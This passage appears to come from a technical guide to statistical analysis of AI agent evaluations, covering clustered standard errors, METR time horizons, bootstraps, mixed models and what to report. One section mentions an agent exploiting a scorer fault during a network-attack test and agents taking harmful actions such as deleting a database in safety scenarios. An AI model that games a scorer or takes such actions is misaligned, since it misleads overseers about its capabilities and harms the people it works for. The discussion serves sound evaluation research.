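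Variants are still better than exact repeats. If the tester had written one version of each story and run it 25 times, the standard error would be 12.7 points instead of 10.1, because the deviation of each version would no longer average out. When stories are expensive, it makes sense to have several variants of each. The square-root rule for repeats also gives the best number of variants per story, with rho_F in place of rho and the cost of a story in place of the cost of a scenario. If a story costs $500 to write and a variant costs $5 to generate and run, that number is √(100 × 0.7/0.3), or about 15.

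The standard error depends on the target, as it did for single scenarios. A company whose agent handles exactly eight procedures may care only about those eight, in which case the choice of procedures adds no error. The standard error is then 3.0 points if the 25 variants are a random sample of the forms each procedure takes, and 2.5 points if the 200 variants are treated as a fixed set.

### Passages and translations

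Question-and-answer benchmarks have had this structure for years. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks several questions about each passage. MGSM consists of grade-school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. In 2024, Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models, first as if all the questions were independent and then allowing for clusters of related questions. The last column below gives the effective number of questions, calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors.

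| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |

The clustered formula starts with the naive variance and, for every pair of questions in the same cluster, adds the product of their deviations from the mean score. If the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, these products are mostly positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the naive one. If questions about one passage are no more alike than any others, the products cancel and the two standard errors are the same.

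The results on RACE-H, another reading-comprehension test, come close to that second case. With about three questions per passage, the ratio of the standard errors implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between questions on the same passage. On MGSM, the correlation between versions of one problem is about 0.3. That is lower than one might expect for the same sum in another language, perhaps because a model can do the arithmetic but still have trouble with one of the languages. So you can't tell how much difficulty questions share just from knowing that they have the same source. These values are for 2024 models, and a tester would have to measure the correlation again for a new one.

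Accounting for clusters can also change the conclusion of a comparison. In Miller's example, which uses invented scores, one model leads another by 2.7 points on MGSM. Each model's naive standard error is 0.9 points, which makes the lead look significant. A paired analysis that accounts for the clusters of translated questions gives the difference a standard error of 1.7 points. The interval for the lead then runs from −0.7 to 6.1 points, so the lead is no longer significant.

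The right cluster depends on how the questions were chosen. Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation. For DROP, that is the passage, because the test's builders chose passages and took the questions that came with them. For generated variants, it is the base story. If one person wrote all eight stories from the same outline, the stories may also be similar in difficulty, and the 10.1 points in the example would then be too small.

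### METR's scarce long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs one of the best-known agent tests, which takes account of task families. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on each task, runs an agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

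According to a note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026), the suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with between 1 and 20 fairly similar tasks. METR allows for the families in two ways. First, each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four single tasks, which is a compromise between counting it as 16 and counting it as one. Second, the confidence intervals come from a bootstrap with three levels:

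1. A program draws families at random with replacement.
2. Within each family it has drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of those tasks, it draws attempts.
4. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this resampling 10,000 times, so the spread of the recorded horizons reflects chance in the choice of families, in the tasks within them and in the runs. METR also leaves out a whole family at a time when it tests how well a curve predicts results that weren't used to fit it, since similar tasks in the fitting data would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

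A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs, and the intervals are still very wide. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The model passes most of the hundreds of shorter tasks, so they provide little information about where its success rate crosses 50%. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported.

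More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't narrow these intervals much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to that model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 or more between runs of the same task, even among tasks of similar length.

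A few related tasks can also change the estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, apparently because it is good at optimisation problems in general. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5% to 10%.

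*How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AI timelines or the race between the US and China from "just 14 samples". It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

The objection is a strong reason not to read much into one model's horizon, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks raises every capable model's estimate together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the rate of growth than in any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion about errors in the human times. Allowing for uncertainty in those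 times widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%, and a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Long tasks are scarce, and METR has twice built more of them. Early in 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

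### More of the wrong tasks

Adding independent scenarios reduces sampling error, but it can't correct for a set that leaves out part of the population or gives it the wrong weight. The mix of tasks can greatly affect the overall success rate. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

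Suppose a tester builds a set of half monitoring tasks and half serving-code tasks, with an expected score of 52%. The standard error is about 4 points with 100 tasks run once each, and about 0.4 points with 10,000. A team that spends nine-tenths of its time on serving code would see a success rate of 30%. The larger test estimates the 52% more precisely, but that is the wrong figure for this team, and neither test's interval includes 30%.

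If the tester knows how common each kind of work is, they can solve this by estimating each kind separately and weighting the results accordingly. That doesn't help with kinds of work that the test leaves out. Tests tend to leave out the same kinds, those whose results a program can't score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favors clear-cut tasks over messy real work, so benchmarks overstate what agents can do, and by a growing amount.

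METR agrees with part of this. On its tracker, it describes the tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work and limited mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. At a given task length, models did worse on the messier tasks.

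It is less certain whether progress is slower on messy work. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and less messy halves of their tasks, but their data end in early 2025 and even the messier tasks had automatic scoring. Naam relies on OpenAI's internal figures, which show slower growth between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. These figures come from real work, but they cover only four months at one company.

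Comparing the two sources directly is also hard. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, which suggests a horizon of a few hours. METR's interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours. However, the models, the tasks and the people whose work set the human times all differ. When METR tested agents on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained it. A task that takes an experienced insider three hours might therefore take METR's timed participants 15 hours or more. METR's interval doesn't account for any of these differences, because its bootstrap only resamples task families already in the suite.

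### What a few scenarios can prove

Some of the most widely discussed safety results come from many runs of very few scenarios. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks, described in the previous section, are an example from 2026.

Results from two networks, both built for testing, can't show how many real companies the model could break into, and AISI doesn't claim they can. According to The Decoder, AISI assumes that such attacks will at first threaten only weak, unprotected networks. The Decoder describes the scope of the threat as still unclear.

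A test meant to show that something is possible does not need scenarios that represent a wider population. One genuine success is enough to disprove the claim that no AI model could carry out a long attack from start to finish, however the tester picked the network. The result is also useful to a security team with a similar network, even if the team does not know how common such networks are. For this purpose, it makes sense to build the scenario so that success is likely, because a failure would then be more informative too.

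Both arguments seem right, because they concern different claims. The reply fails if someone treats the early version's three completions in ten attempts as the chance that an attack on a typical company would succeed. The reply also depends on the success being genuine. If an agent found a leftover password that no real network would contain, or exploited a fault in the scorer, the demonstration shows only that the test was faulty. Reading the records of a few successful runs is a better way to catch such faults than adding more runs.

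Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in all 25 reworded variants of a story. The result probably didn't depend on an accident of phrasing, but it is still evidence from only one story. If the agent takes the action in all 200 variants of eight stories, a tester who treats the variants as independent would conclude with 95% confidence that the action occurs in at least 98.5% of such situations. Treating only the eight stories as independent lowers that bound to 69%.

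Even the cautious bound applies only to stories like the eight in the test. Safety researchers often write stories to provoke the behaviour they are looking for, giving the agent a strong motive and few harmless options. The 69% bound would then describe situations that may be very rare in ordinary use. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, the tester would need to draw situations from records of that use, or at least have several teams independently write stories from a description of the agent's actual work.

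## Which statistical analysis fits which test design?

The right analysis depends on what the tester wants the success rate to describe, how many scenarios there are, and how many times each one is run. The table gives a method for the most common cases.

| Design | Aim | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: about 50 scenarios or more, a few runs of each | Mean for a target population | Standard error across scenario averages, or a cluster bootstrap |
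| Broad, with unequal numbers of runs | Mean for a target population | Average of the scenario rates, or a pooled mean with a cluster-robust standard error |
| Few scenarios | Mean for a target population | t interval on the log-odds scale, or a Bayesian beta-binomial model |
| Any number of scenarios | Mean for a fixed set | Run-to-run variance within each scenario |
| Deep: dozens of runs or more per scenario | Rate in each scenario | A separate Wilson or exact interval for each |
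| Many scenarios, a handful of runs | Rates in all scenarios at once | Beta-binomial, mixed or hierarchical Bayesian model |
| Several agents, scorers or tools | Effect of each factor | Mixed or hierarchical model with crossed factors |

If the scenarios come in families, the family takes the place of the scenario in every row about a target population.

### Broad designs

When a test has many scenarios and a few runs of each, the simplest analysis works well. It treats each scenario's average as one data point. It doesn't need a separate term for random variation between runs, because that variation already adds to the spread of the averages.

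*scBench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of single-cell genetic data, runs each of its 394 problems three times and averages the results, so every problem gets a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. It then calculates a confidence interval from the 394 scores, using the t-distribution with 393 degrees of freedom. The paper treats the problems as roughly independent because their datasets and prompts differ, which is plausible but not certain.

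Unequal numbers of runs leave a choice between two means. Averaging the scenario rates gives each scenario the same weight, and the calculation above still applies. Pooling the runs gives more weight to scenarios with more runs, and it then takes a cluster-robust standard error:

SE² = (1/N²) × Σ_i [Σ_j (y_ij − ȳ)]²

Here N is the total number of runs, y_ij is the score of run j of scenario i, and ȳ is the pooled mean. This is essentially the earlier clustered formula for questions about one passage, with the runs of a scenario in place of the questions.

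The average of scenario rates is usually the safer choice. Suppose runs crash more often in hard scenarios and the tester discards the crashed runs. The pooled mean then leans towards the easy scenarios, and a cluster-robust error doesn't correct that. (Discarding crashed runs can also distort the rate within a scenario, which neither method fixes.)

### What the bootstrap should resample

The cluster bootstrap used earlier for ICC intervals can also give intervals for the success rate. It again resamples whole scenarios with all their runs.

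In July 2026, the job-search company Indeed compared several versions of the bootstrap in a simulation. A simulated model with a true accuracy of 70% sorted inputs into four categories. For each design, the authors generated 2,000 data sets and counted how many of the intervals contained the 70%, a share called coverage. A good 95% interval has a coverage close to 95% and is as narrow as possible. These are the results for 200 inputs:

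| Method | Runs per input | Coverage | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Cluster bootstrap: draw inputs, keep all their runs | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Bell-curve formula on the input averages | 5 | 94.7% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical bootstrap: draw inputs, then draw runs within each | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Draw inputs, then one run of each | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
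| Take the most common answer for each input, then draw inputs | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

The last method fails because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote rather than that of a single run. If every run has a 70% chance of success, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, so an interval around the majority's accuracy soon excludes 70% as scenarios are added. The method would be right for a product that takes a majority vote.

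Unlike the cluster bootstrap, the hierarchical bootstrap counts random variation between runs twice. The observed scenario averages already include that variation, and resampling runs within each scenario adds more. The size of the error depends on the ICC, which was only about 0.025 in Indeed's simulation. At that value, the interval should be about 31% too wide, which matches the table. With five runs and an ICC of 0.6, which is closer to published values for agents, the interval would be only about 5% too wide.

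Keeping every scenario and resampling only the runs within each is appropriate when the scenarios are a fixed set. With few runs, however, this gives intervals that are too narrow. In the six-scenario test, it gives a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 6.2 from the unbiased formula, and a scenario with five successes in five runs contributes no uncertainty. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) avoids this problem by giving each scenario's success probability its own prior distribution, which describes the values considered plausible before the test. A uniform prior works like the imaginary success and failure added to the pilot results earlier, and gives an interval of 43% to 66% for the six scenarios as a fixed set.

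Indeed's simulation had at least 100 inputs, so it doesn't show what happens with fewer. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a harder test, which drew small samples from two real benchmarks and checked how often the intervals contained the score on the whole benchmark. Problems in GSM-Symbolic come from templates with many variants, and those in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories. The clusters here are templates and repositories rather than repeated runs, but the bootstrap has the same difficulty with either kind of cluster.

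| Sample | Clusters | Coverage, ignoring clusters | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 50 templates | 92% | 97% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 20 templates | 69% | 93% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 10 templates | 51% | 85% |
| 40 coding tasks | 2 repositories | not given | 53% |
| 40 coding tasks | 1 repository | 83% | 0% |

The cluster bootstrap is reliable with 50 clusters but poor with ten. If the clusters are repositories and there is only one, every resample contains that same repository, so the confidence interval has no width.

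Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In his simulations of tests with one run per item, nearly every version of the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. One smoothed version reached 95% coverage on graded scores, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew. This advice is consistent with Indeed's results, since the two studies barely overlap. The bootstrap adds little for a plain mean, because the formula applied to scenario averages gave the same interval. It is more useful for statistics such as pass^k, whose standard errors are harder to derive.

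### Six scenarios, six intervals

In the six-scenario test, with five runs each, the observed rates were 100%, 100%, 80%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The methods give widely different results for the mean of a target population.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All 30 runs treated as independent | 39% to 74% |
| Cluster-robust error, multiplier 1.96 | 25% to 88% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 27% to 87% |
| t interval on the scenario rates | 12% to 102% |
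| t interval on the log-odds scale | 17% to 89% |
| Bayesian beta-binomial model | about 29% to 82% |

The cluster-robust standard error is too small here because it measures each scenario's deviation from the sample mean, which is always closer to the six scenarios than the population mean is. Correcting for this multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1), or 6/5, and raises the standard error from about 16 to 17.4 points. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for six data points, for which the t-distribution gives 2.57. The cluster bootstrap has both problems.

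These corrections produce an upper limit of 102%, which is impossible for a success rate. The t interval is symmetric around the estimate and is not capped at 100%. Cutting it off at 100% does not reduce its coverage, but the excess suggests that a normal distribution poorly describes the average of six such scattered rates.

A better remedy is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, where there are no limits, and convert it back:

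1. The log-odds of 0.567 are ln(0.567/0.433) = 0.27.
2. The standard error on this scale is roughly 0.174/(0.567 × 0.433) = 0.71.
3. Multiplying 0.71 by 2.57 gives 1.83, so the limits are −1.56 and 2.09.
4. Converting these to probabilities gives 17% and 89%.

Arawjo recommends this kind of interval for numeric scores on tests with 15 to 100 items, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. The interval is still a reasonable choice for six scenarios, but it is untested with that few.

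The uncertainty of the mean also has an upper limit. Success probabilities vary most when the agent always passes or always fails each scenario, and the six scenarios then provide only as much information as six independent runs. A Wilson interval for a 56.7% success rate in six independent runs is 23% to 85%. The t interval is needlessly wide by comparison, while an interval as narrow as 39% to 74% would require evidence that the scenarios are much more alike than they appear. The same six-run calculation helps when the agent passes all 30 runs. The scenario rates then don't vary, so the t interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, but a Wilson interval for six successes in six independent runs is 61% to 100%.

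Qiu names two other corrections for small numbers of clusters. CR2 adjusts the deviations before squaring them, and for a mean with equal numbers of runs per scenario, it gives the same factor of n/(n − 1). The wild cluster bootstrap tests a hypothesised mean by randomly flipping the signs of whole scenarios' deviations. Six scenarios allow only 64 patterns of signs, so this test can't give very small p-values. How many clusters are enough is partly a matter of judgment. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50, and report that tests with 11 to 20 clusters give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%.

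Earlier tests may supply information that the scenarios don't contain and that no correction can recover. Qiu estimated the ICC from other data and multiplied the naive standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered samples, even with a single repository. For the six-scenario test, an ICC of 0.6 from published agent tests would give an interval of 24% to 89%. The method depends on the new agent resembling the old ones, and its coverage fell as low as 76% for pass@16.

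### Why large-sample formulas fail

The usual interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that specialised benchmarks are often too small for this approximation to hold.

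One simulation study covered 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On 20 questions from a real test of tool use, some standard intervals went past 100%, and others had zero width because a model answered every question correctly. For independent questions, Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals did well at every test size.

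In small samples of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters had the right coverage; the standard and cluster-robust formulas did not. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, since the simulated data came from the same distributions that it assumed. But Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the standard formula even when the data didn't match those assumptions. They don't dispute that the standard formula works with thousands of questions, but they argue for avoiding it because nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and the alternatives are nearly as easy to use.

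### Deep designs and single scenarios

To estimate each scenario's own rate, the tester can calculate a separate interval for each one without the ICC, provided that runs of the same scenario are independent given p_i.

Scenario F had no successes in five runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 43% and an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval of 0% to 52%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a safety claim, the exact interval seems better because its coverage never falls below 95%.

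A tester who wants the intervals for ten scenarios to be right all at once can apply the Bonferroni correction and use 99.5% intervals.

### Estimating all the scenarios together

With only a handful of runs per scenario, separate intervals are very wide. A model of how success probabilities vary across scenarios can narrow them by using the results of the other scenarios. The beta-binomial model has two parts:

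p_i ~ Beta(alpha, beta)

c_i ~ Binomial(r, p_i)

The first line means that each scenario's success probability is a draw from a beta distribution, and the second that its number of successes, c_i, comes from r tosses of a coin with that probability. The mean success rate is alpha/(alpha + beta), and the ICC is 1/(alpha + beta + 1). Once alpha and beta are known, the best estimate of p_i is

(alpha + c_i)/(alpha + beta + r).

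The model in effect adds alpha successes and beta failures to each scenario's results. In the six-scenario test, the mean of 0.567 and the ICC of 0.58 give an alpha of about 0.41 and a beta of about 0.32. The estimate for scenario F is 0.41/5.73, or 7%, instead of 0%. Its upper limit, taking alpha and beta as known, falls from 52% to about 36%. The estimate for scenario A, which had five successes out of five, falls from 100% to 94%.

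Statisticians call this partial pooling. Each estimate moves from the scenario's own rate towards the overall mean by a fraction (1 − rho)/[1 + (r − 1) rho], which is 13% here. If the ICC were 0.1, the fraction would be 64%, and the estimate for scenario F would be 36%. The estimate would move further because, in a set of very similar scenarios, five failures in a row would be mostly bad luck.

Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can mislead about a scenario that the tester has a reason to treat separately. If an agent deletes a database in two of five runs of one scenario and does nothing harmful in 50 other scenarios, the model will pull that scenario's estimated rate of 40% towards zero. Separate intervals, or more runs of that scenario, are safer in such cases.

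A logistic mixed model does a similar job on the log-odds scale:

Y_ij ~ Bernoulli(p_i)

ln[p_i/(1 − p_i)] = b_0 + u_i, with u_i ~ Normal(0, s²)

Y_ij is the result of run j of scenario i, b_0 is the log-odds of success in a typical scenario, and u_i is how much easier or harder scenario i is for this agent than a typical one. The model is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed number, b_0, with random ones, the u_i. It is easier to extend than the beta-binomial, because other influences on success can be added as further terms. The beta-binomial can fit better when an agent always passes some scenarios and always fails others. When alpha and beta are both below 1, as here, the beta distribution concentrates near 0% and 100% more readily than a bell curve of log-odds does.

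In the full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend using mixed models in addition to simple averages. They fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. For the wider population of questions, the mixed models gave estimates similar to the simple averages but with narrower intervals. NIST states that this precision depends on extra assumptions, which evaluators have some ways to check using the mixed model.

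The statistical models also show differences in difficulty that a mean hides. The language models averaged about 83% both on a set of table-reading tasks and on a set of tasks about spotting logical fallacies. But their answers to each table question were more consistent, and the table questions differed more from one another in difficulty. In this report's terms, the table questions had the higher ICC and would gain less from repeats.

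### How much the prior matters

A hierarchical Bayesian model adds priors for the unknown parameters in either of these models, such as b_0 and s. Fitting it gives a range of plausible values for all the parameters jointly, so the interval for the mean accounts for uncertainty about how much scenarios vary.

Ordinary mixed-model software instead picks a single best value of s, which can be exactly zero when pass/fail data are weakly clustered. This happened in a simulation by Mandujano Reyes. He had built the data so that questions in a cluster were related, but the software estimated that they had nothing in common. The clustering then had no effect on the analysis, and there was no obvious sign of a problem. A sensible prior prevents this by spreading some probability over values of s above zero.

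The prior has a large influence when there are only six scenarios, whereas hundreds of scenarios provide enough data to outweigh any reasonable prior. The last interval in the table of six comes from the model and priors of Bowyer and colleagues, in which all mean success rates are equally plausible and alpha + beta follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. These priors alone imply a median ICC of 0.59 and a 95% range of 0.21 to 0.98, which matches most published values for agents. They would be a very poor fit for a test like the one of an agent's own data store, which had an ICC of 0.077, because they give a value that low a probability of less than one in 100,000.

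If a tester assumed an ICC of 0.1 for the six scenarios, the interval would be roughly 36% to 75% instead of 29% to 82%. With so few scenarios, it is worth trying two or three defensible priors and reporting how much the interval changes.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's general framework for fitting hierarchical models to tests with nested levels, such as runs within tasks within domains. The framework is meant particularly for expensive tests of advanced systems. A later study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap under changes in the amount and balance of data. On an agent benchmark, the estimated effect of letting an AI model reason was four times less sensitive to those changes with the hierarchical model than with the cluster bootstrap.

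Partial pooling pulls estimates toward the average by design, so stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. The study also found less bias on question-and-answer benchmarks, which is stronger evidence of accuracy. For a balanced test of one agent on many scenarios, though, the simple average is unbiased, and a hierarchical model would probably add little beyond estimates for individual scenarios.

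### The typical scenario is not the average

Converting b_0 in a mixed model to a probability gives the success rate in a typical scenario, one whose u_i is zero. This is easy to mistake for the mean success rate over the population of scenarios, which is usually closer to 50%.

Suppose b_0 is 2 and s is 2. The agent succeeds 88% of the time in the typical scenario. In a scenario one standard deviation easier, the log-odds are 4 and the rate is 98%. In a scenario one standard deviation harder, the log-odds are 0 and the rate is 50%. The rate rises 10 points in the easier scenario but falls 38 in the harder one, so the average over all scenarios, about 78%, is lower than the typical scenario's 88%.

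The two rates are equal only if scenarios don't vary or if b_0 is zero. A tester who wants the population mean must therefore average the converted probabilities over the distribution of u_i, usually by simulation. Reporting the 88% as the agent's success rate would overstate it by 10 points, and extra runs would not reveal the mistake.

### Scorers, agents and tools

Many tests vary more than the scenario. Two factors are crossed when every level of one appears with every level of the other, for instance when three scorers all grade the same runs. With scorers, the model becomes

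log-odds of a pass = b_0 + u_i + w_ij + v_k

where u_i belongs to the scenario, w_ij to the particular run and v_k to the scorer. The term for the run is necessary because scorers who grade the same run see the same strengths and faults, so their scores aren't independent. If each scorer graded different scenarios instead, a strict scorer and a set of hard scenarios would look the same.

Adding scenarios doesn't average out a scorer's strictness. If average pass rates vary between scorers with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, using one scorer leaves an error of about 4 points however many scenarios there are, and using four reduces it to about 2. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* proposes a framework for this problem that assesses automated scorers and answers the main research question in one analysis. With only two or three scorers, the variance between them is hard to estimate,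 so it may be better to report each scorer's result separately.

Adding scorers can't remove a bias that they all share. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random subset, then correcting the language model's scores by the average disagreement. Suppose a language model grades 60% of all runs as passes. On the random subset, it passes 62% and people pass 54%, so the corrected rate is 60% minus 8 percentage points, or 52%. The interval includes the uncertainty in this 8-point correction. The correction is still needed when the scorer and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations of comparisons on a five-point scale, false alarms peaked at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced false alarms but didn't eliminate them. His software can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs.

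The statistical model should include every term that the comparison depends on. Mandujano Reyes first compared six language models with a random term for each question's subject but not for the question itself. The standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 points. Adding a random term for the question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired analysis, because the statistical model then accounted for both language models having answered the same questions.

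Some variance terms can't be estimated without repeated runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) splits the variance in agent benchmarks between tasks, language models, the software around the models, and combinations of these. Few combinations of task, model and software were run more than once, so when one failed unexpectedly, the analysis couldn't distinguish a bad combination from an unlucky run. Running even a random tenth of the combinations twice would make it possible to roughly separate the two.

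### What to report

Statistics of any kind are rare in this field. According to a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any. A reader needs six things to interpret a success rate:

- the number of scenarios, n, and of scenario families if there are any
- the number of runs per scenario, r, and how the analysis treated crashed runs
- the target, which may be one scenario, a fixed set, or a population with a description of how the scenarios came from it
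- the interval and the method behind it, including the prior for a Bayesian model
- the ICC, with its own interval and its scale (pass/fail or log-odds)
- the average within-scenario variance.

Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score, next to the number of questions and clusters, so most of this fits in an ordinary results table. The two variances can be measured on a small sample. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes using ten runs of 100 randomly chosen questions to decide how many repeats a full evaluation needs.

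A complete statement for the running example could read as follows. The agent succeeded in 17 of 30 runs (56.7%), across six scenarios with five runs each and no crashes. For scenarios chosen the same way as these six, the 95% interval for the success rate is 17% to 89%, from a t interval on the log-odds scale. The ICC on the pass/fail scale is 0.58, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.91, and the average within-scenario variance is 0.117. From the ICC and this variance, a reader can calculate that doubling the runs per scenario would lower the standard error only from 17.4 to about 16.9 points, whereas doubling the scenarios would lower it to about 12.3.
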